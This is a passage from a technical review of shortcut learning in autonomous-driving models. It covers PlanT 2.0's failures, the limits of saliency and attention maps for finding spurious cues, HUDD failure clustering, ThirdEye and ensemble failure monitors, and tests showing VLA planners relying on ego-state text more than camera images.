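As described earlier, PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site in the opposite lane and failed to react to a construction sign without cones. It also adjusted its path for a site to the right of its own lane. All three faults arose because CARLA's construction sites vary so little that the model could learn a fixed response to the cones, whether or not anything was in its way. Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest adding a wider range of obstacles to the training data.

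They also measured how far the car has to turn before the model treats the car's angle as a sign that the road is clear. In the recordings, the road was always clear when the expert pulled out. They turned the car in small steps in four scenes where an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made passing impossible. In all four, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees.

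The training data included examples with the car slightly shifted and turned, to teach the model to recover from small errors. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that these examples reduced the effect of rotation but didn't remove it. They suggest stronger changes of this kind or more varied driving situations, but tested neither.

Another fault involves a CARLA scenario in which a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, so PlanT 2.0 learned to recognise it and brake before the car moves. But CARLA times the manoeuvre according to the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delays it. The ego vehicle then gets closer to the parked car than it ever did in the recordings. At less than 6 metres, the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h, which led to a collision.

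Several other failures have similar causes in the data:

- The expert always changes lanes along much the same curve. When the car started closer to an obstacle, the model didn't plan a steeper curve, and the path ran into the obstacle.
- The expert passes obstacles with very little room to spare, so a small error in the model's path is enough to scrape them.
- The recordings contain no collisions, and after a crash the model often kept accelerating.

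For these, Gerstenecker and colleagues propose more varied expert paths, wider safety margins, more varied timing and a deliberate decision about what a car should do after a crash. They leave all of this to future work, so their study doesn't measure how much any of the changes would improve the driving.

Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests prove that the faults exist, but a handful of altered scenes can't show how often they affect driving. The study also used only one simulator and one expert. They expect camera-based models in CARLA to have the same weaknesses, because most of the causes lie in the data and the expert, but they tested only PlanT 2.0.

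### What a map could have shown

An attention map can help with some of these shortcuts but not others, depending mainly on whether the cue occupies its own region of the image.

| Shortcut | Where the cue is | What a map could show |
|---|---|---|
| Braking when the dashboard light is on (illustration) | One spot in the image | A bright patch on the light |
| Reacting to the cones and not the sign | Particular objects | Bright cones and a dark sign |
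| Swerving for a site in another lane | The site itself | A bright site, as in a correct swerve |
| Braking before a parked car moves | The row of parked cars | Bright parked cars, as in cautious driving |
| Driving on because the car has turned | Every object, the route and the road map | No particular place |
| Staying still because the speed is zero | A number outside the image | Nothing on the camera image |

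The dashboard light is the easiest to catch, because it has its own place in the image and a driver would have no reason to check it. The cones also have their own place, but a developer would expect a good driver to notice them. The dark sign next to the cones reveals the fault, but it is easy to overlook, and a coarse map of a camera image might not separate it from the cones.

When the model swerves for a site in the opposite lane, it attends to the right object but applies a wrong rule, so the map could look the same as in a scene where swerving is correct. Only the planned path shows the mistake. The developer finds it by moving the site, since deleting the site would confirm only that the model uses it.

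No single token represents the car's rotation. PlanT 2.0 receives all positions relative to the car, so turning the car by 15 degrees rotates every object, the route and the road map in the model's input. An object 20 metres ahead, for example, shifts about 5 metres sideways. The model could infer the angle from any of these inputs. Even if it attended mainly to the route, the developer would see nothing odd, because the model also needs the route for ordinary steering.

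Codevilla's model receives its speed as a separate number, so a map drawn over the camera image doesn't show the speed. In a transformer with a token for the ego state, a developer can at least measure how much attention that token gets, which matters for VLA models. A model that receives several consecutive images can also work out its speed from how the whole scene moves, in which case the cue is spread over the images.

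*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) makes a similar point about image classifiers, citing earlier work: saliency maps can explain only spatial shortcuts.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Even if a cue occupies its own region of the image, someone still has to recognise it as spurious. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help with this. For classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds, they planted a spurious cue in the training images of a single class, either a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

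They then checked that the networks had learned the cue by adding it to images that a network had not assigned to the chosen class and counting how often the network switched to that class. They called a network spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

Adebayo and colleagues compared four saliency-map methods, including plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They used an image similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. On the hand X-rays, the maps of spurious networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map of the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. So the maps could confirm a visible cue if the developer already had an image containing it, but they were poor at showing the blur.

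The maps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to normal networks, which didn't use the tag, the maps still resembled the ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. In driving, a map could likewise highlight a roadside sign whether or not the model had learned to use the sign.

To imitate a developer who doesn't know the cue, they compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without it, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. The scores for three of the four methods were only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But gradient maps are noisy, and two normal networks might differ just as much, so a person looking at the maps would not necessarily see a fault.

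### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some normal and some spurious. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some knew beforehand that the model might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: a saliency map from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; a list of influential training images; or scores from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user specifies.

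| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious model, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when the user doesn't know about the cue, and that a warning was not enough for people who used saliency maps.

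The maps may have helped a little, though. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw maps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, a difference Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so it expresses doubt rather than rejection. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Engineers who know their own driving data might do better, but we can't tell from this study.

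### Later replies

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues scored the maps. They tested the measure on artificial maps for which the right result was obvious. An ideal map scored 1.000 for showing a known cue, but a map of pure noise scored 0.965, so the measure hardly distinguished between them.

Their own test replaces the human viewer with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the remaining 60 networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With saliency maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. On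 images from the affected class that didn't contain the cue, it was still right 84% to 90% of the time.

So the maps contain information about cues that people don't see in them. A developer can't yet use this to find an unknown cue, because Cardozo and colleagues trained each classifier on networks with the cue it had to detect. To produce 100 driving models with a particular shortcut, a developer would already need to know what the shortcut was.

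Studies of human users have not overturned the earlier result. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that saliency maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose between models or predict their behaviour. Its sample was too small to detect slight improvements, and it didn't include spurious cues. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of such studies, cites work by Adebayo's team as evidence that saliency maps help detect spurious cues only under some conditions.

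The false alarms have since turned out to be a larger problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second it appeared on half of each, so it gave no clue to the animal, and in a third no training image had it. Networks trained on the first version did use the watermark, because their score for separating cats from dogs (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.

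Five saliency methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the image.

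Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of each value and measured only the total importance in the watermarked area, so they could have missed a subtler difference of the kind that Cardozo's classifiers detected. They also studied saliency maps of image classifiers, and attention weights in a driving model may behave differently. But traffic cones, road signs and brake lights are designed to stand out, so the finding is a good reason to distrust a bright patch over one of them until a removal test confirms that the model relies on that object.

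Developers have to look beyond the maps to work out which shortcuts to test for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that it is hard to decide which features are spurious without knowing the subject. In driving, that includes knowing how the expert behaves. A developer who knows when the expert pulls out to pass an obstacle can suspect that a model relies on the car's own angle, and can check this by turning the car.

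## Grouping maps across many failures

An attention or saliency map describes one frame. A driving model may fail in thousands of test frames, and a developer who studies a handful of maps can't tell which faults recur. Several research teams have therefore computed maps for many frames and had a program compare them, either to sort failures by their likely cause or to warn of a failure while the car is moving.

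### SpRAy and the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a saliency map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups those that are bright in similar places. A person then looks at examples from each group. For a classifier that recognised horses in photographs, the maps in some groups were bright over a source tag printed on many of the horse pictures. The classifier was using the tag as a spurious cue.

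The classifier labeled those pictures correctly, so a search through its errors would have missed the tag. SpRAy could find the shortcut because it also examines images the network gets right. Lapuschkin's team was studying image classification, not driving.

### How HUDD groups failures

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) examines only the failures. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed it with IEE, which makes sensing systems for cars, and described it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). Without it, engineers at IEE would have to inspect every failure image by eye, and could easily miss a dangerous condition that is rare in the test set.

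HUDD first runs the network on a labelled test set and keeps the images it gets wrong. For each of these, it computes heatmaps using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output value among the neurons of the layer below and continues down to the pixels. ("Relevance" in this name means a neuron's share of the output, not the result of a removal test.) In a simple layer, neuron i contributes zᵢₗ = aᵢwᵢₗ to neuron l above it, where a is its activation and w is the strength of the connection, with negative strengths counted as zero. The score of neuron i is

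Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σₖ zₖₗ) Rₗ

Suppose a neuron with a score of 6 takes input from two neurons below it. The first has an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5, and the second has an activation of 1 and a connection weight of 2. Their contributions are 1 and 2, so they receive scores of 2 and 4.

A heatmap here is the table of scores for all the neurons in one layer, so each failure image has one heatmap per layer. HUDD groups the images as follows:

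1. Rescale the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 across all the failure images.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps from the same layer, by squaring the differences between matching entries, adding them up and taking the square root.
3. Put every image in a cluster of its own, then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds the least variation within clusters.
4. Choose the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter.
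5. Do this for every layer, and keep the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

For example, three images might have the heatmaps (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) in a layer with three neurons. The first two are 0.14 apart, while the first and third are 1.2 apart, so HUDD merges the first two. In practice, the heatmap for one layer of AlexNet, the image classifier that most of the tested networks were based on, has 43,264 entries. A network with 5,371 failures has 14.4 million pairs of images to compare. Computing the heatmaps and clusters took between 40 minutes and 14 hours per network.

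Fahmy and colleagues use internal layers because these tend not to respond to details such as the background. But a convolutional layer's heatmap still has separate entries for each position. If a driving model failed to detect cyclists, HUDD might put images with cyclists on the left in one cluster and images with cyclists on the right in another, and a developer would have to notice that the two clusters share a cause.

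### What the clusters contained

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four monitor the driver: one classifies gaze direction, another detects closed eyes, a third classifies head pose, and a fourth locates 27 points on the face. The fifth network recognises traffic signs, and the sixth detects whether a person is wearing glasses. Carmakers use perception networks like these, but none of the six steers a car or plans a path.

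The gaze network's clusters had different causes. In some, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the eye was looking almost along the boundary between two of the network's eight directions. One cluster showed eyes looking straight at the middle, which the network had no class for. Retraining can help with the boundary cases, but the engineers have to add a class for the middle gaze.

The head-pose network had two clusters that Fahmy and colleagues had not anticipated. The faces in them showed white teeth, which stand out in a greyscale image and didn't appear in the training images.

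Fahmy and colleagues checked the clusters against the simulator settings used to generate the images, so that the check didn't rely on anyone's impression. They counted a cluster as explained if some setting, such as the gaze angle, varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all the failures, and if its average was near a value they had listed beforehand as likely to cause errors. This was true of 13 of 15 clusters for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose and 8 of 14 for closed eyes. The images in an explained cluster have a plausible cause of error in common, but confirming that it caused the errors would require changing that feature and running the network again.

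An engineer who looks at five images per cluster would check 80 of the gaze network's 5,371 failure images, or 1.5%. For the network that locates points on the face, which has 71 clusters, the share is 23%.

### Selecting images for retraining

HUDD then uses the clusters to choose new training images from a large unlabelled collection. It sets a quota for each cluster:

U = 0.3 × (number of test images) × (1 − accuracy) × (cluster's share of the failures)

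The factor 0.3 is based on how many images the engineers can label. The traffic-sign network had 12,631 test images and an accuracy of 81.65%, so the total is about 695 images, and a cluster with a tenth of the failures gets about 70. HUDD compares each unlabelled image's heatmap with those of the failures and assigns the image to the cluster containing the closest heatmap. Once a cluster has filled its quota, further images go to the next closest cluster. Without quotas, HUDD would select the whole collection, because every image has a closest cluster, even if the network handles that image well.

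Engineers label the selected images. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes count as much as common ones. It then continues training the network on these images together with the original training set.

Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods that take the same labelling effort. Both label randomly chosen images, but one keeps only those the network gets wrong and the other keeps them all. The table gives each network's accuracy on the test set, averaged over ten repetitions for the retrained networks.

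| Network | Before | After HUDD | After the better random method | HUDD's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| Points on the face | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 |

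Retraining improved results by up to 30 percentage points, but most of the gain came from having more images. For head pose, retraining on randomly selected images gave 22.7 of the 24.1 points. The new images for that network included two faces that were not in the training or test sets, and the original training set had only six faces.

HUDD's remaining advantage may also be an overestimate, because Fahmy and colleagues used the same test set to form the clusters and to score the retrained networks. HUDD selected new images that resembled failures in that test set, while the random methods did not use those failures. This could account for part of HUDD's one- or two-point advantage. Scoring the networks on a separate test set would avoid this problem.

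The retraining doesn't use the engineers' explanations. HUDD selects the same images whether or not anyone has looked at the clusters, so a gain in accuracy doesn't confirm that an engineer identified the right cause.

### Applying HUDD to driving failures

Fahmy and colleagues retested their repaired networks by measuring accuracy on single images. Each image given to a gaze classifier has a correct label, so it is clear which images are failures. With a driving model, it is harder to tell which frame contains the mistake. If a car hits a parked van in a closed-loop test, the mistake may have occurred three seconds earlier, and by the last frame there may be no safe action left. The developer therefore has to decide which frame's heatmap to cluster.

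HUDD measures the distance between two maps by subtracting matching entries. A planner such as PlanT 2.0, which takes a list of objects as input, would need another measure, because two traffic scenes with different numbers of vehicles don't have matching entries.

Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) released HUDD as a tool with two ready-made networks, one for classification and one for predicting numerical values. To use it on another network, developers have to add LRP to that network themselves.

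### Whether the clusters need heatmaps

Later work by the same research group tested whether heatmaps are the best basis for clustering. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 combinations of methods on six networks. One was a simple driving model that predicts a steering angle from dashboard camera images. A prediction counted as a failure if it was off by more than about 10 degrees.

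Attaoui and colleagues created failures themselves so that they would know the true causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly and blurred them, darkened them, added noise, or shrank them inside a black border until the network failed. For some of the networks that process images of the car's interior, they also covered part of a face or placed an unfamiliar object on a seat. They then measured each cluster's purity, which is the share of its images that had the cluster's most common cause of failure.

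Some combinations grouped the images by HUDD's heatmaps or by LRP heatmaps of the pixels. Others used features from networks such as VGG-16, trained to classify ordinary photographs. These features describe what an image looks like and contain no information about the network that failed, but they gave purer clusters. Their median purity was 80%, compared with 65% for a group of methods that included the heatmaps and autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it).

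Attaoui and colleagues suggest that clustering failures by heatmap works poorly when the cause affects the whole image. In their example, one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes. The network may respond to different pixels in each, so the heatmaps differ and the images end up in separate clusters, although blur caused both failures.

The best combination overall used VGG-16 features, reduced them to two numbers per image with UMAP, and grouped the results with DBSCAN, the algorithm that Kim and Canny used for their attention points. Its clusters had an average purity of 94.3%. For 96.7% of the causes, at least one cluster consisted almost entirely of images with that cause. On the steering network, purity reached 98.1%, and all four causes had such a cluster.

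However, the four causes in the steering test (blur, noise, darkness and shrinking) all change the appearance of the whole image. None resembled a spurious cue such as Pomerleau's roadside grass. A network can rely on the lane markings in one road image and the grass in another that looks much like it, and features that describe only appearance cannot separate the two.

Heatmaps did better on faults that the networks already had. On the gaze, closed-eye and head-pose networks, Attaoui and colleagues used simulator settings to identify likely causes, such as a gaze close to a class boundary. HUDD's heatmaps, grouped with UMAP and DBSCAN, gave the purest clusters of any combination, at 92%, compared with 87% for VGG-16. However, they covered only 91% of the causes, while VGG-16 covered all of them. The researchers recommend VGG-16 because missing an unsafe condition is worse than a slightly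 mixed cluster. A developer who suspects a shortcut could reasonably try both methods.

Rare faults remain difficult. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failures, the recommended combination covered it in 85% of cases, but no combination did well when a cause accounted for less than 5%. The recommended combination also produced 174 clusters for 28 causes, so an engineer would see each cause about six times on average. Attaoui and colleagues did not retrain the networks, and they left testing in a complete driving system to future work.

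### Turning maps into a warning

Unlike HUDD, which analyzes failures that have already happened, *ThirdEye* (Stocco et al., 2022) uses saliency maps to predict failures. It relies on the assumption that a driving model produces unusual maps when it is likely to fail. ThirdEye computes a map for each camera frame and reduces it to one number, the suspicion score. This score can be the map's average brightness or the error an autoencoder makes when reconstructing the map. The version that worked best used the map's derivative, or how the map changes over time.

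To set the alarm threshold, the developer records the scores during normal driving, takes the highest score in each short window and fits a probability distribution to these values. The threshold is the score that only 5% of normal windows should exceed, and ThirdEye raises an alarm when a later window exceeds it. With one-second windows, this means about three false alarms a minute on an ordinary drive.

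*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with other ways of predicting failures. The study used DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network similar to PilotNet, in a simulator where a failure means leaving the track. The test set contained 265 failures. Some occurred in rain, snow, fog or darkness, with the network trained only in sunshine. Others occurred in sunshine, with faulty versions of the network that earlier researchers had made by deliberately introducing mistakes into its training.

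The main alternative was a deep ensemble, several copies of the network that start training from different random values. If their steering angles diverge, the monitor treats the situation as uncertain. Grewal and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. The last method, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder trained on normal camera images and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new image badly.

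They scored the monitors with F₃, which combines precision P and recall R as 10PR / (9P + R). It gives much more weight to recall because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. The scores below are averages for warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F₃, all failures | F₃, faulty networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 84% |
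| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 57% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% | 93% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

ThirdEye detected 93% of the failures one second ahead and 82% three seconds ahead. According to Grewal and colleagues, earlier work in this simulator found that three seconds is enough to prevent a failure at 30 mph, the speed in these tests. But about three quarters of ThirdEye's warnings were false alarms. The proportion would be higher on a real road, where failures are much rarer than in a test set built around them. These figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones for ThirdEye, because Grewal and colleagues divided the recordings into windows differently.

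ThirdEye clearly outperformed SelfOracle when the network itself was faulty. The weather was normal in those tests, so SelfOracle, which examines only the camera images, had less to detect. The maps evidently contained some information about the fault. Ensembles did better still, but Grewal and colleagues built them from newly trained networks without faults. These ensembles probably detected the unusual positions that the faulty network had steered the car into, rather than the fault itself.

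Heatmaps were also slow to compute. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles. Even if they mean the five-network ensemble, ThirdEye would take about a quarter of a second per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 3.5 metres. A faster kind of map, such as VisualBackProp, might reduce the delay, but VisualBackProp ignores the network's last layers and might make a worse monitor.

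Small ensembles are therefore the better choice for predicting failures in this setting. None of the monitors repairs the model, and Grewal and colleagues did not use the warnings to stop or correct the car. A suspicion score also doesn't record which region of the map was bright, information that would help a developer find the cause.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, which predicts trouble without attention maps. Foresee uses vehicles' positions, speeds and turning rates to find moments in CARLA drives that ended safely when a small change could have led to a collision. It then reruns a short section around each moment with one change, such as replacing a nearby car with a faster one. This exposed 38% more failures than choosing the moments with SelfOracle. Foresee gives developers more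 failures to examine, but it doesn't identify what the driving model overlooked or relied on in each one.

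## Attention in driving models built on language models

The maps described so far compare one part of a scene with another. A VLA model also reads text about the car's motion and route, and may write out its reasoning, so developers need to know which type of input the plan depends on. A model that plans from the text alone may drive into a stopped lorry that its cameras show clearly.

### Planning from the car's own motion

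This concern predates VLA models. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that used no camera or laser input. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. A network with fewer than 300,000 learned parameters used these numbers to predict the car's path for the next three seconds.

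Zhai and colleagues tested their network on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 drives, mainly from Boston and Singapore, that researchers often use for open-loop tests. Its planned paths were an average of 0.29 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two planners that use cameras. Its paths hit other road users slightly more often than VAD's (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

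In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the past positions, which came from a human's driving. The error was still only 0.35 metres. They attributed this largely to the data, because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where a car can usually continue as before. A rule that continues straight at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than UniAD (1.03) or VAD (1.25) when neither model was given the ego state.

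The ego state alone is not enough for more varied driving. The network from Zhai's team had the largest open-loop error and drove worst in closed loop among the five baseline models in *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with a wider range of manoeuvres.

### Blank images and false speeds

To test whether a planner with cameras also relies on the ego state, Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images. Its object detection score fell to zero, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The images did make some difference to safety, since without them the share of planned paths that hit something rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share that crossed a kerb from 2.47% to 3.71%.

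They then restored the images and changed the speed that VAD received. With the speed set to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, so its error of 6.16 metres is roughly the average distance the real car travelled. Halving the speed gave an error of 3.19 metres, and raising it by half gave 3.20. Both are about half of 6.16, as one would expect if the planned distance were proportional to the speed input.

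A slower car should cover less ground in three seconds, so a strong response to speed isn't a fault in itself. The small response to blank images is more worrying, because the planned distance should also depend on the road ahead.

Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner with and without the ego state, and displayed the network's activations in a view from above. Without the ego state, the activations were strongest in front of the car. With it, they clustered around the car and often behind it, which was a warning sign because the area behind the car is an odd source of information for driving forwards. However, leaving out the ego state raised the path error from 0.35 to 0.55 metres. They tested the change only in open loop, so we don't know whether the planner would have driven better.

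### Training VLA models with inputs withheld

VLA models that write out their reasoning describe the traffic before they plan, which might make them less likely to take this shortcut. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the plan depends on that description. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving. Each sample contains images from eight cameras at a single moment and text giving the ego state, the car's motion over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. The model must write an analysis of the scene and then produce a three-second plan.

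GPT-4.1 wrote the analyses for training. It received the correct positions of nearby objects, the state of the traffic lights and the path the human driver then took, and had to explain that path. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 analyses and sent back two of them.

Song and colleagues then trained several copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a general seven-billion-parameter model of images and text, withholding different inputs from each. They tested the copies on 14 types of scenario, with 200 scenarios of each type. In the closed-loop test, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the car. The table gives scores out of 100 for the three-second horizon.

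| Model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| No past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| No past motion or ego state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| No past motion, ego state or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL before training | 31.50 | 36.99 | 9.87% |

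The model without images or reasoning scored slightly higher than the full model on both tests, although it had slightly more collisions. The gap was larger with LLaVA-1.6, another general model, where the blind version scored 93.03 in open loop and 92.87 in closed loop, compared with 92.22 and 91.32 for the full version. Blind Qwen also matched the full version in the hardest scenarios, which include turns and lane changes.

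The large drop when the model loses its text inputs is weaker evidence of a shortcut. The images all come from one moment, so they can't show how fast the car is moving. When Song and colleagues withheld both the past motion and the ego state, even a model with perfect vision would have had to guess the car's speed. The tie between the blind and full models is more informative, because the images contain pedestrians, traffic lights and stopped cars that are missing from the text.

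The tie also points to weaknesses in the tests. Their horizons are at most three seconds, and a car that carries on as before will rarely hit anything in that time. The closed-loop score combines eight measures, including collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road, but none checks traffic lights, so a blind car can run a red light without losing points as long as it doesn't hit anything. Song and colleagues themselves attribute the high scores partly to weak evaluation.

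### Changing the images and the reasoning

The blind model is a separate network, so its score shows that images aren't needed to do well on these tests, but not that the full model ignores them. To test whether it does, Song and colleagues gave the trained full model images from a contradictory scene. Its scores barely changed, at 92.36 in open loop and 92.27 in closed loop.

They also let the model write its analysis, replaced the driving decision at the end with an incompatible one from another scene, and had the model continue with the plan. The scores were 92.39 and 92.17. If the plan followed from the written decision, replacing it with a wrong one should have led to many wrong plans.

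Both results would be stronger if Song and colleagues had reported how far the planned path moved. The open-loop score counts a three-second path as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres from the recorded position, so a plan could shift by several metres without affecting the score.

### Attention shares by layer

Song and colleagues also measured each input's share of attention in the full model after further training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each scene and favours those with higher rewards. They averaged the attention heads in each layer and took the shares over all the tokens the model was writing. The last row of the table is the remainder, calculated by subtraction.

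| Share of attention on | Reasoning: shallow layer | Reasoning: middle layer | Reasoning: final layer | Planning: shallow layer | Planning: middle layer | Planning: final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.91% | 5.55% | 11.52% | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| Text about the car and route | 3.74% | 5.34% | 10.36% | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| The model's own reasoning | – | – | – | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |
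| Other text | 93.35% | 89.11% | 78.12% | 68.90% | 58.44% | 51.84% |

While the model writes its reasoning, the share of its attention on the image rises through the layers to 11.52%. While it plans, the share on the text about the car and route rises from 11.52% to nearly 27%, and the image share ends below 2%. These shares alone don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that the model plans almost exclusively from the text about the car and route, because more than half of the final layer's attention goes to other text, and the model's own reasoning gets 19%.

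Omnidrive, a VLA model whose designers had tried to reduce its dependence on the ego state, showed a similar pattern. Images got 15.92% of the final layer's attention when the model was detecting objects but only 4.05% when it was planning. The text about the car and route got about 24% during planning.

### Why a low image share proves little

When the model plans, its input also includes several hundred words of its own reasoning, which leaves less attention for the images. Song and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Omnidrive, which writes no reasoning first, gives images a larger share of its attention while planning. In the DriveMind model, the added text explains little of the drop in attention to images. Excluding the reasoning from the total raises the image share only from 1.82% to about 2.3%.

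The 1.82% also has to be compared with the share the images would get if attention were spread equally over all tokens. Even a share far below that could be enough, since most image tokens show sky, buildings or empty road, and the model may need only the few that show a pedestrian.

Visual information can also reach the plan indirectly, through the words of the reasoning. In the middle layer, 5.55% of the reasoning's attention goes to the images, and in the final layer, 19.37% of the plan's attention goes to the reasoning. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1%, more than half of the direct share of 1.82%. A model with dozens of layers has many other indirect routes. The instructions to the model can also pass on visual information if they come after the images.

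A large share of attention doesn't prove that the model depends on the input receiving it. The reasoning received about a fifth of the attention during planning, but changing the final decision in that reasoning barely affected the scores. Researchers who dispute whether attention explains a model's output have found the same kind of mismatch in text classifiers.

The experiments with withheld and swapped inputs avoid these problems. A model that never receives an image can't get visual information through any token or layer. If a model receives the wrong images and its plan doesn't change, the plan didn't depend on the images, however much attention they received. The DriveMind model's low share of attention on images fits the results of those experiments, but alone it would only be a reason to investigate.

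### A sideways speed that isn't there

Song and colleagues propose a test that needs no new training. The test adds a small sideways speed to the text about the car and leaves the images unchanged. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the text falsely adds 1 m/s to the left, a model that followed the error exactly would put the car 3 metres too far left after three seconds.

When the model was given a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed, the end of its planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about 2.2 times as far as if it had followed the error exactly. The model can reasonably use a speed that can't be checked against the images, but it shouldn't exaggerate the error. Song's team also tested GPT-4o without training it on driving, and its endpoint moved by 2.55 metres, 1.35 times the expected amount.

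Song and colleagues also mirrored the car's past sideways motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The DriveMind model then reversed its planned manoeuvre. In every output they inspected, the written reasoning still gave the correct direction while the plan went the other way, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the fault.

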